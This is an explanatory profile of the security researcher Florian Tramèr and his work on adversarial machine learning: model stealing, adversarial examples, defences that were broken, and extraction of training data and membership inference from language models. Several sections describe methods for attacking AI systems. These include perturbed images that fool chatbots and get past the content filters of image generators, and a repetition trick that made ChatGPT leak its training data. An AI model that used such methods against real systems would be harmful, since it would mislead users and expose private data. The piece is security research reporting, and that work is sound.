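# Florian Tramèr on adversarial machine learning and the security of language models

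## Who Florian Tramèr is, and how he showed that models can be stolen

Florian Tramèr is a computer scientist at ETH Zurich who studies how machine learning systems fail under deliberate attack. His field, adversarial machine learning, is like computer security in that it focuses on attackers more than ordinary users. Researchers in the field have learned to fool image classifiers with altered pictures, extract private text from language models and copy models that their owners meant to keep secret. They have had much less success preventing these attacks. In *Position* (2025), Rando, Zhang, Tramèr and colleagues argued that even the field's "toy" problems remain largely unsolved, and that language models have made progress even harder to achieve and measure.

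Tramèr earned his bachelor's and master's degrees at EPFL, ETH's sister university in Lausanne, and his doctorate at Stanford (2016 to 2021) under the cryptographer Dan Boneh. After a year at Google Brain, he joined ETH in 2022 as an assistant professor, where he leads the Secure and Private AI (SPY) Lab. His early projects included FairTest, a toolkit for finding unfair behaviour in data-driven software; Slalom, a way to run neural networks privately on trusted hardware; and attacks on ad blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance.

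Tramèr does much of his work with others. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who was at Google DeepMind for part of their collaboration, appears on more than thirty of the 68 conference papers that Tramèr lists on his CV, so a criticism of Carlini's methods is often a criticism of Tramèr's as well. Tramèr also has a stake in the problems he studies. He co-founded Invariant Labs, a 2024 spin-off from ETH that built tools for securing AI agents (models that take actions for a user, such as sending email). The security company Snyk bought it in June 2025 for an undisclosed price, according to SiliconANGLE's *Snyk acquires Invariant Labs to expand AI agent security capabilities* (2025). His funders include several AI safety programmes. Schmidt Sciences' *Florian Tramèr* describes a grant for guardrails against prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in material that a model reads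 turn it against its user. His CV also lists Open Philanthropy, the AI Safety Fund, FAR AI and the Foresight Institute. These ties are a reason to examine his judgements more carefully, such as how much a given weakness matters, but not to doubt experiments that other people can rerun.

### How a security researcher tests a model

The SPY Lab describes its work as "designing attacks that probe the worst-case performance of a system". Such work starts from a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Nobody can say whether a model is secure without first specifying one. An attacker with white-box access can see the model's parameters, the internal numbers set during training, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs, like any customer of a paid service. A defence that stops a black-box attacker may do nothing against a white-box attacker.

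Most machine learning research reports average performance, the share of right answers on typical inputs. Worst-case security is how well a system withstands the strongest attacker that the threat model allows. A spam filter that catches 99.9% of ordinary spam has excellent average performance, but its worst-case security is poor if a spammer can find one wording that gets through and send it ten million times.

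This is hard to measure because nobody can try every attack. If five known attacks fail against a new defence, the tester has learned only that those five fail. Security researchers therefore insist on adaptive attacks, which are designed using knowledge of the particular defence they target. The history of adversarial examples (inputs changed slightly, on purpose, so that a model misreads them) shows why. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (2023) points to defences that performed well at first and then failed against attacks aimed at their weak components. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) cites more than a dozen papers to support the finding that most proposed defences had been tested incorrectly or incompletely.

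### Copying a model through its own interface

Tramèr was still at EPFL when he and four American colleagues applied this method to new commercial machine learning services. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a smaller firm, BigML, had begun to train models on data that customers uploaded, and on some platforms the customer could then charge other people for each prediction. The model often stayed on the server. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) asked whether a paying user could copy it anyway. (An API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another.) Their attacker has black-box access, knows neither the parameters nor the training data, and wants a copy that gives the same answers, using as few queries as possible. The attacker might want to stop paying fees, study a fraud detector in order to evade it, or learn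 something about the people in the training data.

The weak point was that the services returned more than a label. With "fraud" or "not fraud" came a confidence score, often to many decimal places. Logistic regression, one of the most common models for yes-or-no questions, shows what that gives away. The model multiplies each of the d features of an input x by a weight, adds a constant b, and squeezes the result into a probability p:

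p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b)))

Anyone who knows p can undo the squeezing:

log(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The attacker chose x and now knows the value of the right-hand side, which leaves a linear equation in the d weights and b. Solving for these unknowns takes d + 1 queries, provided none is redundant given the others. For example, three queries recover a model with two features. The input (0, 0) returns p = 0.622, whose log-odds are about 0.5, so b = 0.5. The input (1, 0) returns 0.924, or 2.5 in log-odds, so the first weight is 2. The input (0, 1) returns 0.378, or −0.5 in log-odds, so the second weight is −1.

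On the paper's two-class test models, this took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies matched the originals on every input tested. At Google's prices, the theft would have cost less than ten cents. The number of queries depends only on the number of features, not on how many records the model was trained on.

The same idea worked on neural networks, though their equations are not linear and the attacker has to solve them by trial and correction. For small networks with 20 hidden units, an average of 5,410 queries produced copies more than 99.9% accurate. Decision trees required a different method because they have no smooth formula to invert. A tree sorts an input through a chain of questions until it reaches an end point, or leaf. Each leaf tends to have its own confidence score, so the score can identify the leaf. The attacker finds where every branch divides by changing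 one feature at a time and watching for the score to change.

Tramèr and his co-authors ran live attacks on two of the services. From BigML they extracted a 26-leaf credit-scoring tree in 1,150 queries and about ten minutes, most of it spent waiting for replies. From Amazon they extracted a model of handwritten digits in 650 queries for seven cents, and a model that predicted income from census data in 1,485 queries for fifteen cents. Amazon had documented only part of how it processed inputs, and they worked out the rest by guessing and checking. All the models were small by later standards, and the researchers had trained them in their own accounts on public data. The experiments therefore show that models could be extracted through the interfaces, but they are not evidence that anyone had stolen a real customer's model.

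A stolen copy is also useful for further attacks, since it turns black-box access into white-box access. Earlier researchers had reconstructed faces from a face-recognition model by querying it. Recovering all 40 people in its training set this way would have taken about 800,000 queries. Tramèr and colleagues stole an approximate copy with 41,216 queries, then recovered the 40 faces from the copy without querying the service again.

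The obvious countermeasure is to return only the label. Tramèr and his coauthors tested it with an adaptive attack that searched for inputs near the boundary where the label changes. Against two-class linear models, an average of 827 queries produced a copy that matched the original more than 99% of the time. This was about twenty times as many queries as the original attack needed, but still a small number. Models with more classes required about a hundred times as many queries as the original attack. For neural networks, the attack needed 108,200 queries per model to reach about 98 to 99% agreement, and they doubted that getting a better copy would cost less than simply paying for predictions. Rounding the scores was a less effective defense. Rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference to the equation-solving attack, and even with two places it far outperformed the attack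 on labels alone. However, rounding to three or four places badly hurt the attack on most of the classification trees.

Tramèr and his co-authors discussed two other possible defenses without testing them. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the result of training, protects the data but not the model. A training program that ignores its data and sets every weight to zero is perfectly private, yet d + 1 queries still recover those weights. They suspected that ensembles, which pool the votes of many models, would be harder to copy. The countermeasures they tested made theft more expensive, perhaps too expensive to be worthwhile in some cases, but none made it impossible.

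*An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (2020) credits the 2016 paper with introducing the concept of model stealing. That is slightly generous, since Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek had published a way to extract linear classifiers from labels in 2005. Tramèr and his colleagues built on that work by using confidence scores, extending extraction to other kinds of model, and demonstrating it on commercial services. The USENIX Security Symposium, where the 2016 paper first appeared, gave it a Test of Time Award in August 2026. In the University of Toronto's *Thomas Ristenpart receives USENIX Security Test of Time Award*, Ristenpart, a co-author, said model stealing remains a problem for the companies behind systems such as Claude and ChatGPT.

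### The last layer of a language model

Those systems are far too large for the 2016 attacks. Methods for copying a neural network exactly had since improved, but they worked only on small networks of a simple type and required tiny changes to numerical inputs, which is impractical when the input is text. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), with Tramèr as last author, aimed to copy only the model's final layer.

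A language model assigns a score, called a logit, to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. GPT-4 has about 100,000 tokens. Before it computes the scores, a model has already condensed the text into a much shorter list of numbers, the hidden state. The length of that list, h, is the model's hidden dimension; in Meta's LLaMA models it runs from 4,096 to 8,192, against a vocabulary of 32,000. The final layer is a table of numbers, W, with one row per token and h columns, and the model multiplies the two:

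logits = W × hidden state

Every list of logits is therefore a weighted sum of the same h columns. A point on a flat sheet of paper in a room has three coordinates, but two numbers are enough to locate it on the sheet. Likewise, a list of 100,000 logits is a point in a space of 100,000 dimensions, but all such lists lie in the same flat region of h dimensions.

An attacker can measure that region from outside. The first h responses to random prompts each add a new direction, and every later response is a combination of earlier ones. The singular value decomposition, a standard tool of linear algebra, computes how much the collected responses vary in each independent direction. After the h-th direction the values drop to the level of rounding error, so the attacker can find h by counting the values before the drop. Carlini and colleagues tried this on six open models whose dimensions they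 could look up. For five of them, the count was right or off by one. For the smallest version of GPT-2, it was 757 instead of 768, because the model actually uses only 757 of its dimensions.

The same decomposition also yields the layer itself, W, but only up to multiplication by an unknown invertible h × h matrix. If the owner multiplied W by such a matrix and the hidden states by its inverse, no output would change, so the attacker could not distinguish the two versions with any set of queries.

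No provider gave out full lists of logits, but OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let users add a bias to chosen tokens, a feature meant for steering the output. The researchers used this bias to raise unlikely tokens into the top five, then subtracted the known bias to reconstruct the whole list. They attacked five OpenAI models with the company's permission, and OpenAI confirmed that every dimension they found was correct.

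| OpenAI model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (not carried out) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate, not carried out) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate, not carried out) |

OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs in response, to block the attack or make it more expensive. Hiding the log-probabilities alone would not have been enough, because an attacker could still use the bias feature to recover the logits with roughly fifteen times as many queries. Removing the bias feature stops every version of the attack in the paper, but also takes the feature away from users who had legitimate reasons to want it.

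At OpenAI's request, the team of fourteen did not publish the dimensions of the two GPT-3.5 models, and they deleted the data they had extracted. They saw no obvious way to get from the last layer to the one beneath it, and no immediate practical use for the last layer beyond a hint about the model's overall size. They left open whether such attacks threaten a company more than the cruder method of training an imitation on its model's outputs. The 2016 result, that an attacker could take an entire model for pennies, therefore does not simply carry over to language models. The 2024 attack recovered only one layer, and a change to the API fixed the vulnerability.

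### What he has said about AI risk

The 2024 experiments covered only models whose owner had agreed to the test. Tramèr has spoken publicly about how outsiders should probe and report on secret systems. In *Stealing a Generative AI's Secrets (Responsibly)*, a talk at New York University, Tramèr (2024) described how his team had reverse-engineered companies' secrets, then discussed how disclosure practices might improve.

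He also co-wrote *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), which sets out 18 problems and more than 200 research questions under three headings: scientific understanding of language models, methods for developing and deploying them, and their effects on society. It has contributors from more than twenty institutions, so no single line can be taken as his personal view.

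In an undated statement on his Future of Life Institute profile page, *Florian Tramer*, Tramèr argues that work on existential threats should start before they have fully appeared. He bases this on the unpredictability of AI progress, since new abilities can emerge suddenly and a nearly useless system can become widely deployable in a very short time. He adds that the same research can help with existing harms, including automated weapons and misinformation. The statement, written for a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gives no probability of catastrophe and does not call for a pause in AI research or any particular law.

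He does offer a security researcher's list of questions. He asks how to test a system with superhuman abilities when nobody can supply the right answers, and how outsiders can audit AI systems for flaws when the dangerous systems will probably come from groups that work out of public view. He also asks whether engineers can draw "security boundaries" around a model, so that it has some capabilities and cannot reach others, and whether one AI system could keep another in check or whether that would only "kick the can down the road".

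## Fooling image models, and why he calls robustness unsolved

Much of Tramèr's pessimism about language models rests on a decade of work on a simpler problem, image classification. A classifier f takes an image x, whose correct label is y, and returns a label of its own. An adversarial example adds a small change δ to the pixels so that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is the largest size the threat model allows. The most common norm, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, researchers usually set ε to 8/255, so each colour value, which ranges from 0 to 255, can change by at most 8. Other norms count the changed pixels (ℓ0) or measure the straight-line distance between the original and altered images (ℓ2).

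An attacker with white-box access finds δ by adjusting the image's pixels to raise the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is. The model's parameters, which training adjusted to lower the loss, stay fixed. The standard method, projected gradient descent (PGD), takes many small steps along the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If a step takes the image beyond ε, PGD moves it back within the limit.

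Adversarial training builds this attack into the training itself. At each step the developer looks for the worst δ within the limit, then teaches the model the right answer for the altered image:

minimise over parameters θ: average of max‖δ‖≤ε Loss(f_θ(x + δ), y)

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) called adversarial training the only defence to have stood the test of time without a mathematical proof behind it. It is still only a partial defence, since the best CIFAR-10 classifier in his comparison kept about 79% accuracy under attack at ε = 4/255 and 44% at ε = 13/255.

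An adversarial example made for one model often fools another, a property called transfer. An attacker with only black-box access, who can query a model but not inspect it, can therefore craft an example on a similar public model and submit it to the target.

Tramèr and his co-authors tried to use transfer for defence in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). Faster versions of adversarial training used a single-step attack on the model being trained, and the model could learn to make that attack fail without becoming robust. Their method took the adversarial examples from other, already trained models, which the new model could not influence. It scaled to ImageNet, a far larger image collection, and their most robust model won the first round of a 2017 competition for defences. Attackers then found perturbations that transferred better, and the model's accuracy fell. *Adversarial Examples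 in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that white-box attackers could get around the defence just by adding a random step before the single gradient step.

### Thirteen defences and what happened to them

In 2017 hardly anyone who proposed a defence tested it against adaptive attacks, but by 2020 nearly everyone did. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) asked whether this testing had made the newer defences any better. They picked thirteen defences from three leading machine learning conferences, so independent reviewers had already judged each one sound. Each also had to illustrate a distinct idea, and where two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they took only one. They reported on every defence they had selected. The sample was varied but not random, so the results cannot give a failure rate for the whole field.

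All thirteen defences performed worse than claimed. One example is k-Winners-Take-All. Each layer of a neural network passes a list of numbers to the next, and this defence keeps only the k largest (the top tenth, in the strongest version) and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which numbers are kept, so the output changes abruptly and the gradient becomes useless as a guide. Its designers intended this to defeat attacks that follow gradients. They reported that an adversarially trained version still classified 50.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack.

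Tramèr and colleagues began with ordinary PGD, but ran it for 400 steps where the original test had used 40. The loss fluctuated widely, and the attack seemed to succeed only by luck. They then plotted the model's scores close to a normal image and found flat plateaus with sudden jumps between them, even for changes under 0.1%. A gradient describes only the plateau it is on, so at each step they used 20,000 random perturbations to estimate the average slope over a wider neighbourhood and followed that instead. After 100 steps, the model's accuracy was 0.16%. The same kind of network has more than 40% accuracy with adversarial training alone, so the added defence had made the model much easier to fool.

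Six of the results compare directly. The limit on the attack was about 8/255 in each case except ensemble diversity, where it was 0.01.

| Defence | Idea | Accuracy under attack, original test | Accuracy under new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-Winners-Take-All | Make gradients useless | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Error-correcting codes | Combine models trained on different yes-or-no tasks | 57% | Under 5% |
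| Ensemble diversity | Train several models to differ from one another | 48.4% | 0% |
| Mixup inference | Average the answers over blends with other images | About 57% | 43.9% |
| ME-Net, adversarially trained | Delete random pixels and reconstruct the image | About 50% | 32% |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | Train a separate detector for each class | 55% | 37% |

The last three defenses did not fail completely, but they offered little beyond what adversarial training already provided. Mixup inference ended up within two points of its underlying model. The other two were less robust than plain adversarial training, although ME-Net's random deletions seemed to give a network some robustness on their own.

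The original tests often contained simple mistakes. The ensemble diversity team had run its main attacks for only ten steps. Tripling the step size cut the defence's accuracy from 48% to 26%, and running 250 steps cut it to 10%. Repeating the attack and then adding a different one reduced it to zero. None of this required a new technique. Tramèr and colleagues sent their findings to the teams behind all thirteen defences before publishing, and all but one replied and acknowledged that the attacks worked.

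The study's main conclusion was that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own analysis. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Attacker Moves Second* that simple algorithms already find image perturbations better than people can. A person still had to work out what the algorithm should aim for.

### Can language models break defences themselves?

*AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models could take over that job. An AI agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to write a program that alters the images to fool the defended model. The agent succeeds if it cuts the model's accuracy to less than half its normal level, so nobody has to judge the quality of its reasoning.

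To build the test, Carlini and colleagues searched more than 600,000 papers and selected 211 varied defences with public code. Most would not run even after several hours of work. The team got 51 implementations from 46 papers working, and added 24 tidy versions written as teaching exercises.

The strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke similar shares of the exercises, 79% and 75%, but Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and Sonnet 13%. Exercises are therefore a poor guide to what an agent can do with a researcher's untidy code. Some of the difficulty was unrelated to security. In the first round of tests, no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow library, because the models kept calling functions that version did not contain.

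Those scores come from models released in 2025 or earlier. The closest newer evidence is *Claudini* (2026), in which agents built on leading language models devised white-box attacks on language models that outperformed more than thirty existing methods. That result is hard to reconcile with the 2020 claim that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. It also means defenders can no longer count on a shortage of skilled attackers.

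### Defences that come with a proof

Certified defences avoid this cycle of claim and refutation. Their developers prove that, for a given image, the model returns the same label for every change within ε, so no attack within that limit can alter the label.

The guarantee comes with a large loss of accuracy. In Tramèr's 2021 comparison, the leading certified classifier had proven accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 4/255, about half of what the best uncertified model achieved against known attacks. At 8/255 the figure was 33%. The proof also covers only the norm and distance that the developer chose. It does not cover a sticker on a road sign, for example, which changes a few pixels by a large amount.

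Making a model more robust to one kind of change can make it less robust to another. Tramèr and Dan Boneh described this trade-off in 2019, and *CARE* (2024) warns that training against one type of attack sometimes leaves a model more exposed to others. A model can also become too insensitive to changes in an image. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr and his co-authors made small changes that altered what people saw in an image, but certified models kept giving the old label, as their proofs guaranteed they would.

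### Why detection is no shortcut

Tramèr proved that detecting altered images, so that a model can refuse to answer, is nearly equivalent to classifying them correctly. Many researchers had thought detection was easier, even after *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) reported ways around ten detectors.

Tramèr defines a detector as a classifier that can also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε on an image x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right label or rejects. He proves that any such detector can be converted into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2.

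Suppose the classifier receives x̂, an altered image no more than ε/2 from the original x. It runs the detector on x̂ and, if the detector gives a label, returns it. If the detector rejects, the classifier searches all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and returns that image's label. The search cannot come up empty, because x itself lies within range and the detector accepts it. Nor can it return a wrong label. Whatever image x′ it finds satisfies

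d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

and within ε of x the detector never accepts an image under the wrong label. The same reasoning appears in the theory of error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

Searching every nearby image would take far too long for this classifier to be practical, but the theorem is useful for checking other people's claims. One CIFAR-10 detector supposedly had 75% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9. If so, a slow classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45 must exist, but the best known classifier had only 30%. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that 12 implied classifiers well beyond the state of the art, a breakthrough that none of the detectors' developers had claimed.

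A defender of those detectors could argue that the implied classifiers are impractically slow, and that such robustness might be unremarkable with unlimited computation. Tramèr concedes that nobody knows whether this is true, but he points to evidence against it. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images but fails on new ones, which suggests that the obstacle is a lack of data more than a lack of computing power.

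Failing the check casts doubt on a detector, but passing it also doesn't show that the detector works. A detector called The Odds are Odd passed, with an implied accuracy of 66%, below the known 79%. But the 2020 study had already defeated it with attacks that fooled the classifier every time and were never rejected.

### Perturbations as protection

Some people have used adversarial perturbations defensively. The tools Fawkes and LowKey subtly alter photographs of a person's face before the user posts them. If a company scrapes the altered pictures to train a facial recognition system, the system should fail to recognise ordinary photographs of the person.

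In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021), Evani Radiya-Dixit, Tramèr and colleagues argued that perturbing photos before posting them gives users a false sense of security. There is no real arms race, because users can't change the perturbation on a photo once a company has copied it, and that perturbation has to fool every model anyone later trains on the copy. But the company can run the public perturbation tool on other photos and train a model to recognize faces despite the changes. It can also just wait, since newer recognition models defeated perturbations designed against older ones.

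Artists face a similar problem with image generators, which can learn to imitate a style from a handful of works. Glaze, developed at the University of Chicago, adds perturbations meant to make a generator learn the wrong style. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Robert Hönig, Javier Rando, Carlini and Tramèr tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They found that ordinary image processing, such as upscaling, removed much of the protection. In their user study, people compared imitations from generators trained on protected and unprotected art. With the best of the simple methods, people chose each close to half the time for all three tools, which is what would happen if the protection had no effect.

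The Glaze team had warned users from the start that a future algorithm might overcome the tool. They responded to the study with an update meant to resist its methods, and they defend Glaze as a way to make imitation harder when artists have few other options. That is a reasonable aim against people who will not bother with an extra processing step, but the study's processing took little effort. An update also cannot protect pictures that someone has already copied. Artists who post work because they believe Glaze makes it safe could end up worse off than those who never post it.

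### Making an honest model say false things

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, including Tramèr, argue that fooling image models now matters outside the laboratory because people ask chatbots to check whether pictures are genuine, compare products and moderate content. For years, sceptics could fairly question its practical importance, since someone who wants to confuse a camera can often just cover up a sign.

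The attack relies on transfer from CLIP models, which are freely available and convert an image or a caption into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The attacker alters a picture until its embedding in several CLIP models resembles that of another image or phrase, while the picture looks much the same to a person. The researchers used PGD, an existing algorithm, and knew nothing about the internals of the commercial models they targeted. The altered images still fooled GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2.

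In one test, they altered eight photographs of famous historical events to resemble the phrase "fake news", then asked six models whether the events were real. Gemini called them fake every time, Grok 97.5% of the time, GPT-5.4 67.5% and Claude 37.5%. In another test, they altered a picture of an acne drug, which can cause severe birth defects, to resemble a prenatal supplement. Five of the six models called it safe in pregnancy on all five attempts, and only Gemini recognised the drug.

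The headline success rates, 22 to 100% across six models, come from larger tests of identity recognition and content filters, which did not include Claude Opus 4.6. For identity, the researchers made 90 altered portraits of ten celebrities. Four models failed to name the real person in 84 to 96% of cases, but named the person the attacker had chosen in only 22 to 54%. In the filter tests, image generators that had refused to edit explicit pictures accepted 70 to 100% of the altered versions, depending on the model and the disguise, and the output still showed the original content. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the safety check relies on the embedding, while the part that draws the new image works from the visible picture.

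Alignment training teaches a model to be honest and to refuse harmful requests, but it does not correct misperceptions like this one. A model that mistakes a pictured product for a prenatal supplement and calls it safe is being honest and helpful, so its training to refuse harmful requests does not apply. Its reputation for honesty makes the false answer persuasive.

The attacks have weaknesses. The researchers chose the pictures and disguises by hand. Prominent text often reveals the real content, and the drug picture needed a perturbation limit four times the usual size. Some perturbations are visible at high resolution, and a long answer may name the product the model identifies in the picture. But an attacker can try many versions in private and post only the one that works, so a defence that stops 95% of attempts may not be enough.

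Zhang and colleagues reported the problem to xAI, the maker of Grok, in February 2026 and had received no reply when they published. They do not expect image models to become robust soon, because a basic technique from about a decade ago still works on them. They propose three changes to the systems around the models: having chatbots describe what they see before giving a verdict, using cryptography to tie a photograph to the camera that took it, and limiting how far a platform spreads its chatbot's answers.

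## What models reveal about their training data, and how that data can be corrupted

A model's parameters hold traces of its training data, and an attacker can sometimes extract that data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed that large language models memorize some passages even though, on average, they predict unseen text nearly as well as their training text. Researchers had thought extraction unlikely because this small average difference suggested that the models had learned general patterns instead of particular passages.

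They had GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on public web pages, generate 600,000 passages, then looked for ones it might have memorized. High confidence wasn't enough to identify them, since GPT-2 was also confident when it repeated one phrase over and over. They therefore compared its confidence with a second measure, such as how much an ordinary file-compression program could shrink the passage. A repeated phrase shrinks a lot, but a random-looking web address doesn't, so if GPT-2 is confident about the address, it has probably memorized it.

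The researchers picked 1,800 candidates, searched for them online, and had OpenAI check them against the training data. These checks confirmed that 604 were memorized, and the best version of the attack was right 67% of the time. Sixteen of the passages contained private individuals' contact details. All of this was already public, but someone who lists a phone number on a software project's page has not agreed to have a chatbot repeat it elsewhere. The attack collected whatever text the model produced and could not target a particular person.

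In 2022 Carlini, Daphne Ippolito, Tramèr and others found that memorization grew with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appeared in the training data, and the length of the prompt. Each relationship was roughly logarithmic, so every tenfold increase in model size, for example, added about the same amount of memorization. Removing duplicates from the training data therefore helps, but GPT-2 had memorized some strings that appeared in only one document.

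Earlier checks, done by hand, missed most of the training data that models leaked. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues automated the check in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), counting a passage only if at least 50 consecutive tokens exactly matched a source. Larger models generally leaked more. Matching passages made up 0.29% of the output of the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA and 0.79% of the output of the 65-billion-parameter version.

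ChatGPT at first seemed far safer, at 0.02%, because its training as an assistant had taught it to answer users rather than continue their text. But the researchers found a repetitive task that eventually made it abandon its chatbot style, after which it copied training text about 150 times as often. For $200 they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages, the longest over 4,000 characters, along with personal details of dozens of people. OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so they compared the output with nine terabytes of public web text and must have missed some matches. The attack did not work on any other commercial model they tried. They gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing. The more lasting finding is that assistant training had hidden the memorized text without removing it.

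### Why blocking exact copies is not enough

Blocking outputs that exactly match the training data does not fully prevent leaks. Ippolito, Tramèr and others built a filter in 2022 that caught every exact match, but models still produced near copies with small changes to capitalization, spacing or the names of variables in code. Near copies can still expose private information, since a phone number reaches the same person however it is punctuated. Edoardo Debenedetti, Tramèr and colleagues showed in 2023 that filters can also create a new leak. If a system refuses to complete an exact passage, an attacker can infer that the passage was in its training data.

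Apertus is an open language model that ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in 2025, with Tramèr among its many co-authors. To limit recitation, its training method ignores a small share of the tokens in each passage, and picks the same ones whenever the passage recurs. The model never learns to predict those tokens from that passage, so it tends to depart from the text when it begins to recite it. This protects against long word-for-word copying, but the model can still learn a fact that appears in many wordings, such as someone's address, and the method offers no mathematical guarantee to anyone whose data is in the training set.

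### Testing whether an item was in the training data

Membership inference is a less ambitious attack than extraction. The attacker already has an item, such as a patient's record, and wants to know whether it was in a model's training set. If the model was trained only on records of patients with one disease, membership reveals the patient's diagnosis.

Models usually have a lower loss on items they trained on, so early attacks guessed "member" whenever the loss fell below a fixed threshold. But a clear photograph of a car can have a low loss even if the model has never seen it. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, a paper Tramèr co-wrote, set a separate standard for each item. In their Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, the attacker trains many models on similar data, half of them with the item and half without. The attacker records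 each model's confidence in the right label and converts it to log-odds, as in the 2016 theft attack. Within each group the results roughly follow a bell curve, so the attacker needs only its average and spread. The attack then compares how well the two curves explain the target model's score:

Λ = p(score | item in training set) / p(score | item not in training set)

Suppose that models trained with a certain photograph average a score of 6, models trained without it average 2, and both groups have a standard deviation of 1. The target model scores 5, which is 99.3% confidence. The height of a bell curve at z standard deviations from its average is proportional to e^(−z²/2), so

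Λ = e^(−0.5) / e^(−4.5) = e⁴ ≈ 55

The score is 55 times more likely if the photograph was in the training set than if it was not. For an easier photograph, with averages of 5.5 and 5, the same score gives a ratio of 0.88, which is weak evidence against membership. A fixed threshold would classify both photographs the same way.

Carlini and colleagues also changed how researchers score these attacks. An attack that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else has the same accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about everybody, but only the first is a threat to anyone. A better measure is the true positive rate (the share of members the attack identifies) when the false positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags) is very low, such as 0.1%. On CIFAR-10, the fixed-threshold attack was right 59.4% of the time overall but found no members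 at that false positive rate. LiRA found 8.4% of them, about four times the best earlier result. On a collection of Wikipedia text, it found only 1.4%.

LiRA's drawback is that it requires training up to 256 extra models. Each took six minutes for small images, but nobody could do this for a leading language model. LiRA is still a standard attack, and *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) says it is widely regarded as the best black-box attack at very low false positive rates.

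### Why membership inference is not proof in court

Authors and news publishers suing AI companies would like to use such tests as evidence. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, with Tramèr as last author, argue that the tests cannot serve as proof. A plaintiff would have to show that the test rarely gives a positive result when a company did not use the work. That depends on how the company's model would have behaved if it had trained without the work. An outsider cannot find this out, because the training data and methods are secret and retraining the model would cost far too much. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, had already warned that a defendant could discredit these tests before a jury, because they often flag items that merely resemble the training data.

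Researchers had tried to estimate the false positive rate using text that appeared after a model's training ended, but newer text differs from older text in other ways. In *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) measured how much this matters by building "attacks" that don't use the model at all. In one popular test set, the members are Wikipedia pages from before 2017 and the non-members date from 2023 or later. At a 5% false positive rate, the best published attack found 43.2% of the members, while a simple program that used only which words each text contained found 94.7%.

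Blind methods, which ignore the model, beat the best published results on all eight test sets examined. Some of the margins were tiny, such as 79.9% against 79.6% on a combined measure of accuracy. But blind methods should do no better than chance, so even a tie would show that the test set was flawed.

Comparing a published work with its unpublished drafts fails for another reason. Suppose J.K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random, with "Harry Potter" and "Leo Osborne" equally likely. A model trained without the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data would include reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles about him.

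Zhang and colleagues do accept three kinds of evidence that a model trained on a particular text. In the first, a publisher draws a random string from a large set, hides it in an article's code, and later ranks every string in the set by the probability the model assigns to it. If the model did not train on the hidden string, that string is no more likely than any other to rank near the top, so its chance of landing in the top k of N strings is at most k/N, or 1% for the top ten of a thousand. Calculating this chance does not require retraining the model. A watermark, which slightly favours certain words throughout a text, works on the same principle. The third kind of evidence is extraction, because coincidence is not a believable explanation when a model produces a long, distinctive passage from a short prompt.

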